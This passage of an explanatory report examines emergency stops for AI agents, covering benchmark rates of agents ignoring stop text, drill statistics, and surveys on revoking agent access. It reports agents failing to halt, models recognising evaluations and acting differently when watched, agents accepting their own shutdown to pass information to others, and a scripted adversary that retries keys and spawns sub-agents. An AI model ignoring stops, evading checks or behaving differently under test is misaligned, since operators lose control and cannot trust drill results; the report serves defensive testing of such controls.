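Even the best result would be weak protection for the refund shop. If each of 40 jobs independently had a 98% chance of stopping, all 40 would stop only about 45% of the time. At AutoGuard's average rate, about 21 jobs would keep running. These figures are rough because the benchmark used harmful web tasks, not refunds.

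The true rates could also be lower, because Lee and colleagues made sure every agent received the text unless it had already refused. A real agent might skip the page or cut the text out of a long document. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. They also used each agent's own sequence of steps to judge whether it had stopped, and did not check whether the harm occurred.

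#### Why this is a different test

KILLBENCH measures whether an agent chooses to stop after reading a text. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test controls such as a gateway refusing the agent's calls or a payment provider rejecting its credentials. The low scores are therefore not evidence that emergency stops fail in general, but they do suggest that the unanswered messages in the OpenClaw case were not an isolated incident.

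The two kinds of stop also fail differently. A text stop may work on one job and fail on the next, so it needs many trials on each model, including each new one. A gateway rule usually works for every call that passes through the gateway but not for calls that go around it, so repeating the same call adds little, and the shop learns more by looking for another route.

Tests of both kinds of stop need to include harmless tasks. With the direct instruction on the page, agents completed only about 1% of their legitimate tasks. A drill that counted only how many faulty jobs ended would give a high score to a stop that shut down the whole shop, so the refund drill includes five jobs on version 7.

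### How much a run of clean drills proves

Suppose the shop runs 60 drills and the stop works every time. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a stop that seldom fails will often get through 60 drills by luck. If the stop fails with probability p and the drills are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

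```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n     because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

If a stop works in all 60 drills, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/60, or 5%. A stop with a true failure rate of 5% would pass all 60 drills only about 4.6% of the time, so 60 clean drills are fair evidence that the rate is lower. They aren't enough to support a claim such as "99% reliable".

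| Clean drills in a row | 3/n | Exact upper bound | Time needed at one drill a quarter | Time needed at one drill a night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 2.5 years | 10 days |
| 20 | 15% | 14% | 5 years | 20 days |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 15 years | 2 months |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 75 years | 10 months |

Drills with a full staff take too long to repeat enough times to show that the failure rate is low. Automatic drills on test accounts could run every night, but they would leave out the operator who has to notice the fault and find the right button. The shop needs both kinds of drill and should keep their totals separate.

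If one of the 60 drills fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 8%, and fixing the cause may invalidate some of the earlier results.

#### Drills are seldom independent

The calculation assumes that the drills are independent. Suppose a stop fails only when the operator's emergency login has expired, which is the case on one day in 20. If the shop runs its 60 drills on 60 days chosen at random, it has about a 95% chance of discovering the problem. If it runs all 60 on one afternoon, the chance is only 5%. If every drill succeeds, the formula gives the same 5% bound for either schedule, although the second tests the login on only one day.

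Stopping 40 jobs in one drill counts as only one drill, because all the jobs depend on the same gateway rule. If an operator misspells the version number, the rule will miss all of them. The 40 jobs do give the shop more evidence about things that can vary between jobs, such as whether each leaves usable records.

The shop can make its drills more independent by varying the day, the operator, the server and the stage at which it interrupts the jobs. The bound still applies only to conditions like those in the drills. Sixty drills with a healthy gateway give no bound on how often the stop fails when version 8 is flooding the gateway with calls.

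### When an agent behaves differently in an emergency

An agent may also act differently in a drill because its model recognises the test. Lee and colleagues cite Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos, which found signs that, in shutdown scenarios, the model was aware of being evaluated but did not say so. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* reports that agents in the OpenAI incident reasoned about their evaluation, and that some accepted the end of their own runs to pass information to others.

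A refund agent could respond well to a stop message in a drill and badly in an emergency, even if it has no hidden motive. In a drill, the customers may all be called "Test", the orders may be tidy and the conversations short. In an emergency, the agent might have a long and confused record, or be following instructions that an attacker put in a customer's email. More realistic test cases would reduce this difference, but the shop can't be sure it has removed every clue that the agent is in a drill.

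A gateway blocks a call whether or not the model treats the situation as a test. Drill results for gateways and revoked credentials should therefore predict what happens in an emergency better than drill results for stop messages do. The agent's behaviour still matters, because if it stops after one refusal, the drill doesn't test the other routes that a misbehaving agent might find.

The shop can test the stop by replacing the model with a script that behaves as badly as its developers can make it. The script would ignore stop messages, repeat every refused call, try any key it finds, start new sub-agents and offer store credit when payments fail. If the stop works against the script, the shop no longer has to assume the model will cooperate for any of those actions.

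A scripted test covers only the attacks its developers thought of, and another AI system might find more. The three US agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before operators rely on them, but using AI only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems. For the shop, that means running AI attacks only on an isolated copy, with credentials that no live system accepts.

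### How ready companies say they are

Several companies that sell security software have asked organisations how quickly they could cut off an agent. Their answers differ enormously.

In October 2026, the research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 900 senior technology leaders, 600 in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom, for Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 6% could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, and that 58% had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident.

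Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) is far more reassuring. In its survey of 306 security executives in six countries, completed in June 2026, 26% could revoke an agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours. Okta doesn't make clear whether the 55% includes the 26%. Only 5% could not identify or stop a rogue agent.

In one survey, 26% of respondents said they could act within minutes, while in the other, 6% said they could act within an hour. Chance alone can't explain this difference. Gravitee surveyed technology leaders, while Okta surveyed people responsible for security, who may know more about the controls or be more inclined to vouch for their own work. The questions may also have differed, and respondents may have pictured different tasks, such as disabling one account or finding and removing every credential the agent holds.

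Both surveys suggest that confidence is a poor guide to control. Gravitee found that the share of respondents who felt "very prepared" for an agent incident fell from 47% to 29% in six months, while the share of agents they monitored and secured barely changed. Okta found that German executives were the most confident in their oversight of agents, although 58% of them placed their organisations in the two lowest of Okta's four maturity categories.

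Revoking an agent's access is also only part of stopping it. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) describes a survey by Delinea, another seller of access controls, in which some organisations could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end the agent's live session. These organisations could truthfully report revocation within minutes while the agent was still working. In the same survey, 42% of the IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.

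An hour can be a good response time in some settings. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test of agents, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. An hour would be too slow for the shop's refund jobs, which finish in ten minutes.

None of these surveys reports how many respondents had timed a stop. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests a better question, which is how long an organisation would take to replace every credential and when it last did so in practice rather than on paper. The refund shop could answer a similar question about its emergency stop with the date of its last drill, the longest stop latency and the number of late actions.
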